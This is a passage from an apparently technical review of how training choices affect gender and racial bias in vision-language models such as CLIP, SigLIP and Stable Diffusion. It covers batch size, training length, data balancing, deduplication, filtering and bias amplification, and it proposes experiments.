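Hard negatives could strengthen or weaken a stereotype. Nurses and doctors wear similar clothes in similar rooms, so when a batch contains both, any feature that separates them lowers the loss. If most nurses in the data are women and most doctors are men, gender is one of those features. But the batch may also contain a photograph of a female doctor, and a model that relies on gender will match her to the nurse's caption, which raises the loss. The net effect depends on how skewed the data is and on whether the encoder can detect better cues than gender, so its direction has to be determined by experiment.

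SigLIP's loss treats negatives differently. It asks of every image-caption combination separately whether the two belong together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-z_{ij}\,(t\cos(v_i,e_j)+b)\right)}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for a mismatch, and the model learns the scale $t$ and the offset $b$ during training. SigLIP's penalty for the doctor caption depends only on how close that caption is to the photograph, whereas CLIP's also depends on how well the nurse caption fits, because the two captions share a denominator. A larger batch still adds more mismatches to SigLIP's loss, including hard ones, but they don't change the term for the correct pair. If batch size affects bias mainly through competition between captions, SigLIP models should be less sensitive to it.

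The large checkpoint studies can't test this prediction because none of them isolates the effect of batch size on bias. A direct test would be to train CLIP and SigLIP models on the same data with small and large batches, using several seeds for each.

### Training length

OpenCLIP's checkpoint names include most of the information needed to separate training length from data size. The largest encoder in the LAION-2B series is labeled laion2b_s39b_b160k. The first part is the training set, "s39b" means 39 billion samples seen, and "b160k" means batches of about 160,000 pairs. Since LAION-2B has 2.32 billion pairs, 39 billion samples amount to about 17 passes through the data. At that batch size, they also amount to about 244,000 weight updates.

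OpenAI's models saw 12.8 billion samples in batches of 32,768, which makes about 391,000 updates. The LAION model saw three times as many samples but made fewer updates, so which trained longer depends on the measure. This also complicates experiments on batch size, because doubling the batch either halves the number of updates or doubles the number of samples seen, and the investigator has to choose which to hold constant.

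Longer training could reduce or increase bias. Networks learn common patterns before rare ones, as Hooker points out, so a model whose training stops early may associate nurses with women but not yet recognize male nurses. More training would then reduce the stereotype. But a model trained on the same image-caption pairs many times may start to memorize individual captions, including offensive ones.

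Across most public models, training length and data size vary together, so their effects are hard to separate. Wolfe and colleagues could separate them because they tested 27 LAION models that Cherti and colleagues had trained at every combination of data size and training length. The table shows the number of passes over the data for each combination.

| Distinct pairs | 3 billion samples | 13 billion samples | 34 billion samples |
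|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 37.5 | 162.5 | 425 |
| 400 million | 7.5 | 32.5 | 85 |
| 2 billion | 1.5 | 6.5 | 17 |

Models in the same row were trained on the same data for different lengths, while those in the same column were trained for the same length on different amounts of data. Both comparisons also change the number of passes over the data. No design can avoid this, because the number of passes is the number of samples seen divided by the number of distinct pairs. If models in the bottom row are more biased than those in the top row after 34 billion samples, the cause could be the greater variety of pairs or the smaller number of repeats.

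Wolfe and colleagues found no significant effect of training length, but their regression fitted one slope for all 34 attributes. If longer training strengthened some prejudices and weakened others, that slope could still be near zero. One could check this by subtracting each attribute's score at 3 billion samples from its score at 34 billion for every combination of encoder and data size, which would give nine matched differences per attribute.

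The models that Wang and colleagues trained at Google may be the best for tracking how bias changes during training. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, towards the end of a run, and weights saved before then are not comparable with a finished model. Wang and colleagues lowered it at nine points, from 3 billion to 100 billion samples, in each of nine runs, and tested the resulting model each time. This produced 81 finished models, in which training length, data size and encoder size vary separately. Their main results include gender scores only for models trained for the full 100 billion samples. Scores for the other eight lengths would show whether the preference for the label "Male" is there from the start or grows during training.

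The public can already do something similar with language models. Pythia is a family of language models with public weights from many points in each training run, and *PolyPythias* repeats the training with new seeds. An investigator can therefore check whether a change in bias during one run recurs in the others. Bias may differ across those seeds even if accuracy is stable, as it did across the 25 copies of BERT.

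## Changing the training data and keeping the model fixed

Released checkpoints that differ in training data nearly always differ in something else too. Researchers who train their own models can change the data while keeping the encoder, loss function, tokenizer, batch size and number of samples the same. This also controls for unrecorded differences, which regression and matching cannot do. If the bias score then changes by more than it varies between random seeds, the data caused the change.

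The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues typically needed 64 of Google's TPU v2 chips for 1.3 days to train one model on a billion pairs. That is about 2,000 chip-hours per model, or 300,000 for their 150 models. At DataComp's smallest scale, training and testing a model takes only about four hours on an H100 graphics processor, according to *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026). But accuracy on ImageNet peaks at around 5 per cent at that scale, as Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *FairDeDup*, and a model that recognizes so little may not have learned the stereotypes an investigator wants to study.

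An investigator who removes pairs from a training set also has to either repeat the remaining pairs more often or train for less time. This matters little if 10 per cent of the pairs are removed, but it can matter a great deal if half are.

### Unequal representation and unequal association

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues separate two kinds of bias in a dataset. Representation bias means that one group appears more often than it should. Association bias means that a label, such as an occupation, is more common in one group than in another. In this invented example, each dataset has 1,000 photographs:

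| | Men | Women | Male engineers | Female engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Dataset B | 500 | 500 | 80 | 20 |

Four in five engineers are men in both datasets. In A this is only because there are more men, since 10 per cent of each group are engineers. In B the groups are the same size, but 16 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women are engineers. The formal definitions are

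$$\text{representation bias}=\max_k\left|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[s_k]\right|$$

$$\text{association bias}=\max_{k,r}\left|\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\right|$$

$s_k$ is 1 if a pair shows group $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\pi_k$ is the target share for that group, and $y_r$ is 1 if the pair shows occupation $r$ and 0 otherwise. If the target share is one half for each gender, A has a representation bias of 0.3 and no association bias, while B has no representation bias and an association bias of 0.12.

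A model can also have both kinds of bias. To measure representation bias, the team compared the average probabilities of "man" and "woman" on 8,000 random ImageNet images. Wang and colleagues later measured it in a similar way. To measure association bias, the team averaged the gaps between men and women across occupations on three sets of photographs.

### How the balancing algorithm works

The algorithm, called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, decides which pairs to drop so that both kinds of bias in the data fall together.

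1. **Label the pairs.** An image classifier looks for gender and occupation in the picture, and a text search looks for them in the caption. The algorithm keeps the two sets of labels apart because merging them can hide a bias. In the paper's example of eight pairs, the merged labels show no correlation between gender and occupation, but the correlation is 0.58 in the images and −0.60 in the captions.
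2. **Set the constraints.** Each pair gets a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. The weights should satisfy $|\mathbb{E}[q(s_k-\pi_k)]|\le\epsilon_R$ for every group and $|\mathbb{E}[q(s_k-\pi_k)y_r]|\le\epsilon_D$ for every combination of group and occupation, where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances. The first condition brings each group's overall share close to the target. The second does the same within each occupation.
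3. **Find the weights.** The program keeps every weight as close as possible to $\eta$, the overall share of pairs to keep, and adds a penalty for each violated constraint. It works through the pairs one at a time and adjusts a multiplier for each constraint. If the pairs kept so far include too many female nurses, the multiplier changes so that later pairs with female nurses get lower weights.
4. **Sample.** The program keeps each pair with probability $q$. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could keep at most 90 per cent of the pairs and still meet the constraints.

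If 80 photographs of nurses show women and 20 show men, and the target is an equal split, the program gives the photographs of men a weight of 1 and those of women a weight of 0.25. This leaves about 20 of each and removes about 60 per cent of the nurse photographs. The loss over the whole dataset is much smaller because most image-text pairs on the web don't show people at work.

The team tested two versions of the balanced data. One balanced only gender and occupation, while the other also removed correlations between gender and about 40 objects, such as computers and briefcases, which the team called proxies. Even if the data shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, a model could still link pilots to men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data.

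### What balancing changed

Balancing reduced both kinds of bias in the models. Adding the proxies reduced representation bias further, especially in models with longer vectors that trained on more data, but it made balancing less effective against association bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest this happened because the algorithm could not satisfy the extra constraints and the original ones at the same time.

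The two kinds of bias also responded differently to the order of training. The team trained some models on one version of the data and switched to the other after 10 or 90 per cent of the run. Representation bias depended mostly on the version used last, even when that version made up a tenth of the training. Association bias depended on how much of the run used balanced data, whichever version came last. A developer can therefore correct a general preference for "man" by briefly fine-tuning on balanced data, but weakening the link between gender and occupation takes balanced data for most of the training.

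Longer training on the original data also increased association bias, which is some of the most direct evidence that training length matters. Balancing the data reduced the bias that longer training would otherwise have reinforced.

In a larger test, the team trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, one of them on data balanced with the proxies. They paired a random photograph of a man with one of a woman and had each model choose which person had a given occupation. The table shows each model's largest gap, for any occupation, between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

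| Photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69 per cent of the time. After balancing, it still did so about 65 per cent of the time. Balancing removed between an eighth and just over a quarter of the gap, depending on the photographs.

Some or all of the remaining gap may also come from the data, because the classifier and the text search miss some labels, and the data may still link gender to occupation through objects that aren't on the list. The experiment therefore gives a lower limit on the data's contribution. The paper does not report how much the results vary between seeds for these two models.

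Most of the image-text pairs that balancing removed had people in them, and the number of detected adults fell by about a quarter. In the smaller experiments, the models became better at classifying objects and worse at matching photographs with captions. The team saw the same changes when it dropped randomly chosen pairs with people. The paper doesn't report bias scores for those models, only their quality, so it is unclear how much of the fall in bias came from having fewer people in the data.

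### SigLIP 2

Google used the same balancing method to train SigLIP 2, a new family of public models. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report much lower representation bias in these models than in the original SigLIP. A score of zero means that the model matches random pictures to "men" and "women" equally often, and a score of 35.5 means that it matches them to "men" 85.5 per cent of the time. So400m is a Vision Transformer with about 400 million parameters.

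| Encoder and resolution | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 256 | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| ViT-L/16, 256 | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| So400m/14, 224 | 33.3 | 7.4 |
| So400m/14, 384 | 33.9 | 7.5 |

The encoders have the same architecture in both versions, but much else changed besides the balancing:

- The training objective gained a captioning task and, for the last fifth of training, two tasks that use only images.
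- The tokenizer changed to a multilingual one with 256,000 entries.
- A tenth of the pairs now come from web pages in languages other than English.
- The two smallest encoders went through an extra stage in which a larger model helped to select their training examples.

The multilingual data is unlikely to explain the improvement, because an earlier SigLIP trained on multilingual data scored 37.3. The gap in accuracy between photographs from richer and poorer households, which the balancing did not address, fell only from 32.0 to 31.1 points for ViT-L/16 at 256 pixels. The bias that the method targets fell much more, which suggests that balancing caused most of the improvement. Retraining SigLIP 2 on unbalanced data would test this.

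Tschannen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less representation bias. In SigLIP 2, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 lowers the bias score by 12.1 points at 256 pixels, but in the original SigLIP the same step lowers it by only 0.1. The effect of encoder size may therefore depend on the data. The difference could also come from the extra stage at the end of the small encoders' training, which used selected examples. This stage covered 4 billion of their 44 billion training examples, or 9 per cent, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that the last tenth of training largely determines representation bias. If the selection upset the gender balance, the small models would have lost some of the benefit of balanced data.

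The balancing also targeted links between gender and occupation, but Tschannen and colleagues publish no score for them. These links are a harder problem than representation bias, so the fall in representation bias doesn't show whether SigLIP 2 has weaker occupational stereotypes.

### Removing duplicates

Developers also change their data to save money. Web collections contain many near-identical images, and a program called SemDeDup can remove half of LAION-400M with little loss of accuracy in the trained model. It uses a CLIP model to turn each image into a vector, sorts the vectors into 50,000 clusters and looks for near-duplicates within each cluster. From each set of near-duplicates, it keeps only the image farthest from the cluster's centre.

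Slyman and colleagues tested how deduplication affects bias and designed an alternative, FairDeDup, that differs only in which duplicate it keeps. They wrote captions for 110 combinations of characteristics such as age, gender and skin tone. Within each cluster, FairDeDup tracks how closely the images it has kept match each combination. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least represented combination. Tracking each cluster separately prevents it from making up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping more female nurses.

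They trained a ViT-B/16 on the full dataset and on each of the halved datasets. They used FACET, a collection of photographs of people, to measure the gap between groups in how often each model recognized each of 52 occupations and other roles. On FairFace, they computed the logarithmic version of Max Skew for the top 1,000 search results. Lower values are better on both measures.

| | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
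|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, gender, average gap | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| FACET, gender, largest gap | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| FACET, skin tone, average gap | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| FACET, skin tone, largest gap | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| FairFace, gender skew | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| FairFace, race skew | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| FairFace, age skew | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

Ordinary deduplication increased every gender measure in the table and had mixed effects on race and age. FairDeDup brought gender skew almost back to the full-data level and lowered race skew, but it raised age skew by more than a fifth. The abstract's claim that FairDeDup "consistently" improves on SemDeDup is therefore too strong.

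The comparison with the full dataset changes the length of training as well as the data. Every model made 16 passes over its training set, so the model trained on the full dataset saw about 6 billion samples, while the other two saw only about 3 billion each. Deduplication and shorter training could each have changed the bias, and the results cannot separate their effects. Training a fourth model on the full dataset for 3 billion samples would separate them.

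SemDeDup and FairDeDup can be compared more cleanly, because both kept half of the data and trained for the same length. However, the differences are small, and there is only one training run per dataset. The largest gap on FACET is especially sensitive to chance. The two methods differ on it by 0.048 for gender, but a role could qualify with only 25 photographs in each group, and a single photograph would then change the result by 0.04.

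When Slyman and colleagues applied both methods to FACET, where they could check the labels, the selection also made little difference to the mix of people. Groups other than masculine-presenting people made up 32.9 per cent of the people in the full collection, 31.9 per cent after SemDeDup and 32.3 per cent after FairDeDup. These differences are consistent across ten repetitions, but a shift of half a point is unlikely to have a large effect on bias. The mix may have changed more in LAION, where duplicates are more common.

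### Whose images and texts a filter removes

Filtering for quality changes the data much more. The usual method, which LAION used, is to drop pairs whose image and caption embeddings have low cosine similarity. DataComp's standard version keeps the 30 per cent of pairs with the highest similarity, which is a threshold of 0.243 when OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 is used for scoring.

This filter, like CLIP training, improves the fit between the model and the data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) explains that training adjusts the model to fit fixed data, while filtering keeps the model fixed and selects the data that fit it. If OpenAI's model links doctors with men, it may give a photograph of a female doctor a lower score with the caption "doctor", and the filter may then remove the pair even though the caption is right.

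*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool to look for such effects. Its main measure was the pass rate, the share of pairs the filter keeps.

In a sample of 11,000 pictures with a single face, Amazon's face-recognition software labelled about 59 per cent of the faces as male before filtering and 62 per cent afterwards. Among older adults, the filter kept pictures of men more often than pictures of women, but among children and teenagers it kept pictures of girls more often than pictures of boys. It kept captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" less often than captions with other identity terms. It also kept 48 per cent of English captions but only 30 per cent of all captions, so the English share of the pairs rose from 36 per cent to about 57 per cent.

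Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification" because the filter removes more of the groups that were already under-represented. The results for gender and language fit this description, but those for race do not. White faces were by far the largest group in the unfiltered data, yet they had the second-lowest pass rate. Asian faces had the lowest and Black faces the highest.

The finding most relevant to stereotypes is that captions with "technology" or "career" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also mentioned women. Such a filter would strengthen these associations in the data as well as change the size of each group. But some of the differences are probably due to chance. Hong and colleagues selected the words with the largest differences, a word needed only 100 captions to qualify,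 and the list for men also includes "Texas" and "comfortable".

Differences between websites could also explain part of these patterns, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Some sites describe their pictures carefully and others don't, and some groups may appear more often on one kind of site. Hong and colleagues did not train any models, so their results show how the filter changes the data but not how much this changes a model's bias.

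Gadre and colleagues tested models trained on filtered data. On FairFace, the model trained on their best filtered set mistook 20.7 per cent of Black men, 19.3 per cent of East Asian men and 17 per cent of Southeast Asian men for women. A model trained at the same scale on CommonPool pairs and four outside collections performed better. Curation can therefore affect errors for particular groups, although these are errors in recognizing gender, not stereotypes.

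### Filters trained for the purpose

The filter behind the DFN datasets also scores each image-caption pair by cosine similarity. Fang and colleagues first trained it on a private dataset with captions that people had checked, according to *Data Filtering Networks*. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and on COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned everyday photographs. To build DFN-2B, they kept the highest-scoring 15 per cent of CommonPool.

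Some models that scored 30 points below OpenAI's on ImageNet selected equally good training data, so the most accurate model is not necessarily the best filter. The quality of the filter's own training data mattered more. Replacing even a small part of a clean training set with unfiltered image-text pairs from the web made the filter much worse at selecting data.

Experiments by Fang and colleagues show how strongly filtering the training data can affect a model when nothing else changes. A ViT-B/32 that saw 128 million samples reached 17.6 per cent on ImageNet with unfiltered data and 28.9 per cent with data selected by a filter trained on CC12M. They measured only performance, but measuring social bias in the same models would have shown directly how filtering affects it.

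### Why filtered data looks both worse and better

The evidence from released models conflicts. Ghate and colleagues found the highest association scores in models trained on DFN data. Sarridis and colleagues found some of the best worst-group accuracies in models trained on DFNDR-2B, a dataset derived from DFN-2B.

One possible explanation is that a model learns every association, including stereotypes, more strongly from cleaner pairs. Suppose 80 per cent of the photographs correctly captioned "nurse" show women, while those wrongly captioned "nurse" show men and women equally often. If half of the "nurse" captions are wrong, 65 per cent of the photographs with that caption show women. If a filter reduces the wrong captions to 10 per cent, the share rises to 77 per cent, even though the filter ignores gender.

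Firmer learning is probably part of the explanation, but the results of Ghate and colleagues show that it can't be all of it. Associations about objects grew stronger with accuracy, but most of those about people did not, and the object tests could explain only about half of DFN's lead over LAION.

The two measures also capture different things, so both findings could be true. For example, suppose a model's score for "blond" is the sum of three parts: $+a$ for a blond person or $-a$ for anyone else, $+b$ for a woman or $-b$ for a man, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "blond" when the sum is above zero. Suppose also that in a test of pleasantness, only gender and noise affect the score, and gender has the same weight as before. With equal numbers of men and women, $d=2b/\sqrt{1+b^2}$.

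| Training data | $a$ (hair) | $b$ (gender) | Worst-group accuracy | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.89 |
| Clean | 3 | 1 | 98% | 1.41 |

Cleaner data strengthens both the hair colour cue and the gender cue, but it strengthens the hair colour cue more. The model therefore makes fewer mistakes about blond men, while its association between gender and pleasantness grows. Both effects depend on the cues becoming stronger relative to the noise.

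Investigators can check this explanation without training any new models by computing both measures for gender on the same photographs, using the many checkpoints that appear in both studies. If the measures capture different things, they should be only weakly correlated across models.

The models also differ in ways unrelated to filtering. Most of DFNDR-2B's lead on UrbanCars, a test without people, coincides with its synthetic captions, distillation and different architecture. The association result is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from a few DFN checkpoints and combines tests about people with tests about objects.

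Together, these points make a real contradiction unlikely. The evidence that DFN filtering improves worst-group accuracy is weak, and the evidence that it strengthens associations about people is only somewhat better.

### The experiment that would decide

Retraining one encoder on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same pool would separate the explanations. DataComp's pools are nested, so the 128 million pairs of its medium pool also belong to the pool from which Fang and colleagues selected DFN-2B. Because they released DFN-2B, an investigator can find the pairs that appear in both and doesn't need the private filter. About 19 million pairs should qualify. The investigator would train a ViT-B/32 for 128 million samples on each of four sets:

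- the whole medium pool;
- a random 15 per cent of it, to show the effect of having fewer distinct pairs and repeating them more often;
- the DFN selection, which is the same size;
- a version of the DFN selection resampled so that each combination of gender and occupation is as common as in the random set.

Each model would then be evaluated on the association tests, with people and objects scored separately, on a test of crime labels, and on the CelebA test of worst-group accuracy. The most important comparison is between the DFN selection and the random set.

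| Association scores about people | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Higher with the DFN selection, and still higher after resampling | Cleaner pairs strengthen the associations |
| Higher with the DFN selection, but not after resampling | The filter changes which groups appear with which occupations |
| The same with the DFN selection and the random set | Other differences between the released models produced the earlier result |

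If association scores and worst-group accuracy both rise in the same models, the two earlier studies don't conflict.

With five seeds for each set, the experiment needs 20 training runs. Training at the smallest DataComp scale takes about two hours on an H100, and the medium scale has ten times as many samples, so 20 medium-scale runs would take roughly 400 H100 hours. All the models have to be newly trained because web images disappear, so an older checkpoint would have trained on different data. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* reports that only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the smallest pool were still available.

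Medium-scale models may be too weak to show subtle prejudices, which Wolfe and colleagues found only in models trained on 2 billion pairs. The investigator should therefore repeat the comparison between the DFN selection and the random set at DataComp's large scale, with a ViT-B/16 and 1.28 billion samples. Fang and colleagues reached 67.8 per cent on ImageNet with filtered data at that scale. Each run would use only slightly more samples than each of the more than 150 runs by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues.

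## Predicting a model's bias from counts in its training data

Retraining a model on altered data shows whether the data affects a bias, but it takes a lot of computing. Researchers who have the training set can instead count how often women and men appear in it with each occupation, then check whether the model's associations follow those counts. If they do, the data "drives" the bias in one sense of the word.

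In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) predicted gender bias from counts in the training data. LAION-400M has captions but no labels for the people in its pictures, so they had to make those first.

### Labelling 200 million people

The team could use only 376 million of the original image-caption pairs, about 91 per cent, because the other images were no longer online.

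1. **Find the people.** A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable at that size. This left 200 million people in 108 million images.
2. **Make training labels.** Three models that accept images and text labelled 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels.
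3. **Train a classifier.** They fine-tuned a SigLIP model on these boxes and ran it on all 200 million. It was right on 97 per cent of held-out boxes, 95 per cent of people in PHASE and 90 per cent in FACET, where the team suspects errors in the human labels.
4. **Label the images.** An image counts as female if everyone in it with a recognizable gender has the label "female", and as male by the same rule.

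The team labelled race and ethnicity in a similar way, with seven categories. All the labels record how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify.

Two people then checked 648 images. They and the classifier never disagreed about whether someone was male or female, but the people sometimes chose "unclear" where the classifier had relied on clothing. For race and ethnicity, the team measured agreement with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but many of the labels are open to dispute.

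The counts alone show stereotypes in the data. About 42 per cent of the boxes show men and 35 per cent show women. Compared with the whole dataset, images whose captions contain crime words have a 57 per cent higher share of men, a 51 per cent higher share of Black people and three times the share of people who look Middle Eastern.

### Fitting the line

Girrbach and colleagues took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two published lists. They kept words that appear in at least 100 captions, which left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from the other. For each word, they found the images whose captions contain it, kept those that show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women.

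They then calculated the association score $d$ for each category, with the category's name in place of the pleasant and unpleasant items. Here $d$ is the standardized difference between the name's average cosine with images of women and its average cosine with images of men, so a positive score means that the word lies closer to the images of women. The last step is to fit a straight line that predicts $d$ from the share of women. Here is an invented example with five categories:

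| Category | Women in the data | Model's score $d$ | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Teacher | 70% | −0.1 | 0.26 | −0.36 |
| Journalist | 50% | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Lawyer | 30% | −0.5 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| Mechanic | 10% | −0.4 | −0.52 | 0.12 |

The best line rises by 0.013 for each additional percentage point of women. The squared errors add up to 0.324. The squared distances of the five scores from their average, which is zero, add up to 1.00. The share of the variation that the line explains is therefore

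$$R^2=1-\frac{0.324}{1.00}=0.68$$

For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, using the longer list of categories, the real $R^2$ was 0.57 when the images of women and men were computer-generated faces, 0.64 when they were photographs from PHASE and 0.71 when they came from LAION-400M. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was worse for the shorter list, probably because it has more adjectives, which often describe things other than people.

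The team also tested Stable Diffusion. For every category, they generated 100 images, each showing one person of recognizable gender, and measured the model's bias as the share of women. $R^2$ was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few images of non-white people have captions that mention the categories. It is therefore unknown whether racial stereotypes follow the counts as closely as gender stereotypes do.

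### How to read the fit

$R^2$ compares categories within one model. It can't show whether one model is more biased than another, or how much a model adds to the bias in its data. Suppose three image generators train on the same data and produce these percentages of women:

| Category | Data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90 | 90 | 98 | 80 |
| Teacher | 70 | 70 | 74 | 60 |
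| Journalist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Lawyer | 30 | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| Mechanic | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Model A matches the data, B exaggerates every imbalance by a fifth, and C's share of women is ten percentage points lower than the data's in every category. $R^2$ is 1 for all three because each model's results lie on a straight line when plotted against the data. B's amplification would show up in the slope of its line, and C's shift towards men would show up in the height of its line.

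With CLIP, the slope can't show whether the model amplifies the data's bias, because the data's bias is a percentage and the model's is a standardized difference in cosine similarities. With Stable Diffusion, both are percentages, and Girrbach and colleagues suspect an S-shaped relation that pushes the model's percentages towards the extremes, as in B. They also found many categories that show mostly women in the data but mostly men in the generated images, which looks more like C.

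The 30 to 40 per cent of variation that the line leaves unexplained is not the model's share of the bias either. Several other things contribute to it:

- **Errors in the counts.** A category needs only 100 captions to qualify, and not all of their images show only women or only men. If 30 do, and half of those show women, the share has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.
- **Indirect co-occurrence.** A word can acquire a gender association from other words. "Caregiver" might often appear near "nurse", for example, even in captions whose images show nobody.
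- **Curved relations.** These seem to matter little, since a cubic curve raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.
- **Random variation between training runs.** No count can predict this part.

An investigator could narrow down the cause without training a new model by comparing the line's errors for two models trained separately on LAION-400M. If both models associate "teacher" with men more than the counts predict, the cause is probably something they share, such as an uncounted feature of the data, a counting error or the training method. Errors that appear for only one model come from that model's design or from chance.

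$R^2$ also depends on how much the counts vary across categories. For example, if a fitted line has an $R^2$ of 0.64 and the spread of the counts halves while the errors stay the same, $R^2$ falls to 0.31. The team tested 59 crime words and 42 personality traits separately and found only a weak positive correlation, which they attribute to the small samples. The narrow range of the counts is probably another reason, since nearly all the crime words lean male.

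The most serious doubt is that the counts may capture stereotypes common across the web rather than the effect of LAION-400M. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of the larger LAION-5B, yet counts from LAION-400M predict its bias about as well as they predict CLIP's. Applying the same counts to OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a different collection, would be a useful control. If $R^2$ were nearly as high, the fit would be weak evidence of an effect specific to LAION-400M.

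Comparing two datasets would be a stronger test. If "lawyer" appears with women more often in one dataset than in another, a model trained on the first should associate the word more with women. The team has already labelled the people in CC12M, whose mix of genders and races is similar to LAION-400M's. A better overall balance of groups is therefore unlikely to explain the CC12M network's low association scores in the regression by Ghate and colleagues, although the words that appear with each group may differ between the two datasets.

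### Amplification under controlled conditions

To tell whether a model amplifies a bias, an investigator has to know exactly how biased the data is. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) therefore created the bias themselves in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took collections of small pictures of objects and randomly assigned half of the object types to a "positive" class and half to a "negative" one. They inverted some of the pictures, like photographic negatives, so that inverted and normal pictures formed two groups. They trained networks to tell the positive and negative classes apart.

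The team inverted a share $\tfrac12-\epsilon$ of the positive pictures and $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ of the negative ones. At $\epsilon=0.3$, 20 per cent of the inverted pictures and 80 per cent of the normal ones are positive. For each group $a$ and class $t$, they compared the network's predictions with the true labels:

$$\Delta_{at}=P(\text{predicted class }t\mid a)-P(\text{true class }t\mid a)$$

Their measure averages these differences, after reversing the sign wherever a group and a class occur together less often than they would by chance. If the network labels 15 per cent of the inverted pictures and 85 per cent of the normal ones as positive, every prediction rate has moved five percentage points in the direction of the existing bias, and amplification is 0.05. A negative value would mean the network weakens the bias.

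The networks amplified the bias whenever the data was partly biased. With the data held fixed, the amount of amplification depended on the network's size. The smallest networks amplified the bias strongly, medium-sized ones less, and the largest somewhat more than the medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on whatever is easiest to detect, which here is the inversion, while a large one can detect both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to become more confident. Amplification also depended on the amount of regularization, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, and the setting that gave the highest accuracy did not give the least amplification.

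Amplification was greatest early in training. The networks quickly learned the pictures that fit the pattern and only slowly learned the exceptions. When the researchers had the network recognize whether a picture was inverted and used the objects as the groups, early training weakened the bias instead. In another experiment, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group, and amplification appeared when the group picture was more visible.

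If the same holds for photographs of people, models should amplify gender stereotypes most for occupations that are harder to recognize than gender, such as those without a uniform or tools. But the experiments used two artificial groups, two classes and small convolutional networks that were not trained on captions.

The effect of training length may also differ in other settings. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), a mathematical analysis, predicts almost no amplification after short training, whereas Hall and colleagues found the most amplification at that stage. It predicts that longer training increases amplification in models on one side of a size threshold and reduces bias below the data's level in models on the other side.

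### When prompts differ from captions

With web data, apparent amplification can come from comparing the wrong things. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's images of 62 occupations with the training images whose captions mention them. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, amplification is

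$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

For "engineer", 25 per cent of the training images and 10 per cent of the generated ones showed women. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so $A=40-25=15$ points. The average of $A$ over all occupations was 12.57 points.

But the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", did not mention gender, while more than half of the captions did. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. They mentioned it for 68 per cent of the female mechanics but only 30 per cent of the male ones. If a quarter of all mechanics in the images are women, women are only about 13 per cent of the mechanics whose captions don't mention gender. A model that reproduced that share exactly for a neutral prompt would seem to amplify the bias compared with all the images. For engineers, women made up 10 per cent of the images with gender-neutral captions, the same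 share as in the generated images.

The researchers therefore made the captions and prompts more alike in several ways:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions as prompts | 0.68 |
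| Training captions without gender words as prompts | 2.05 |

The 0.68 is low partly because some captions contain gender words, and the model generated the gender specified in those captions 98 per cent of the time. The 2.05 is therefore the better estimate of how much bias the model itself adds, and it is small but significantly above zero.

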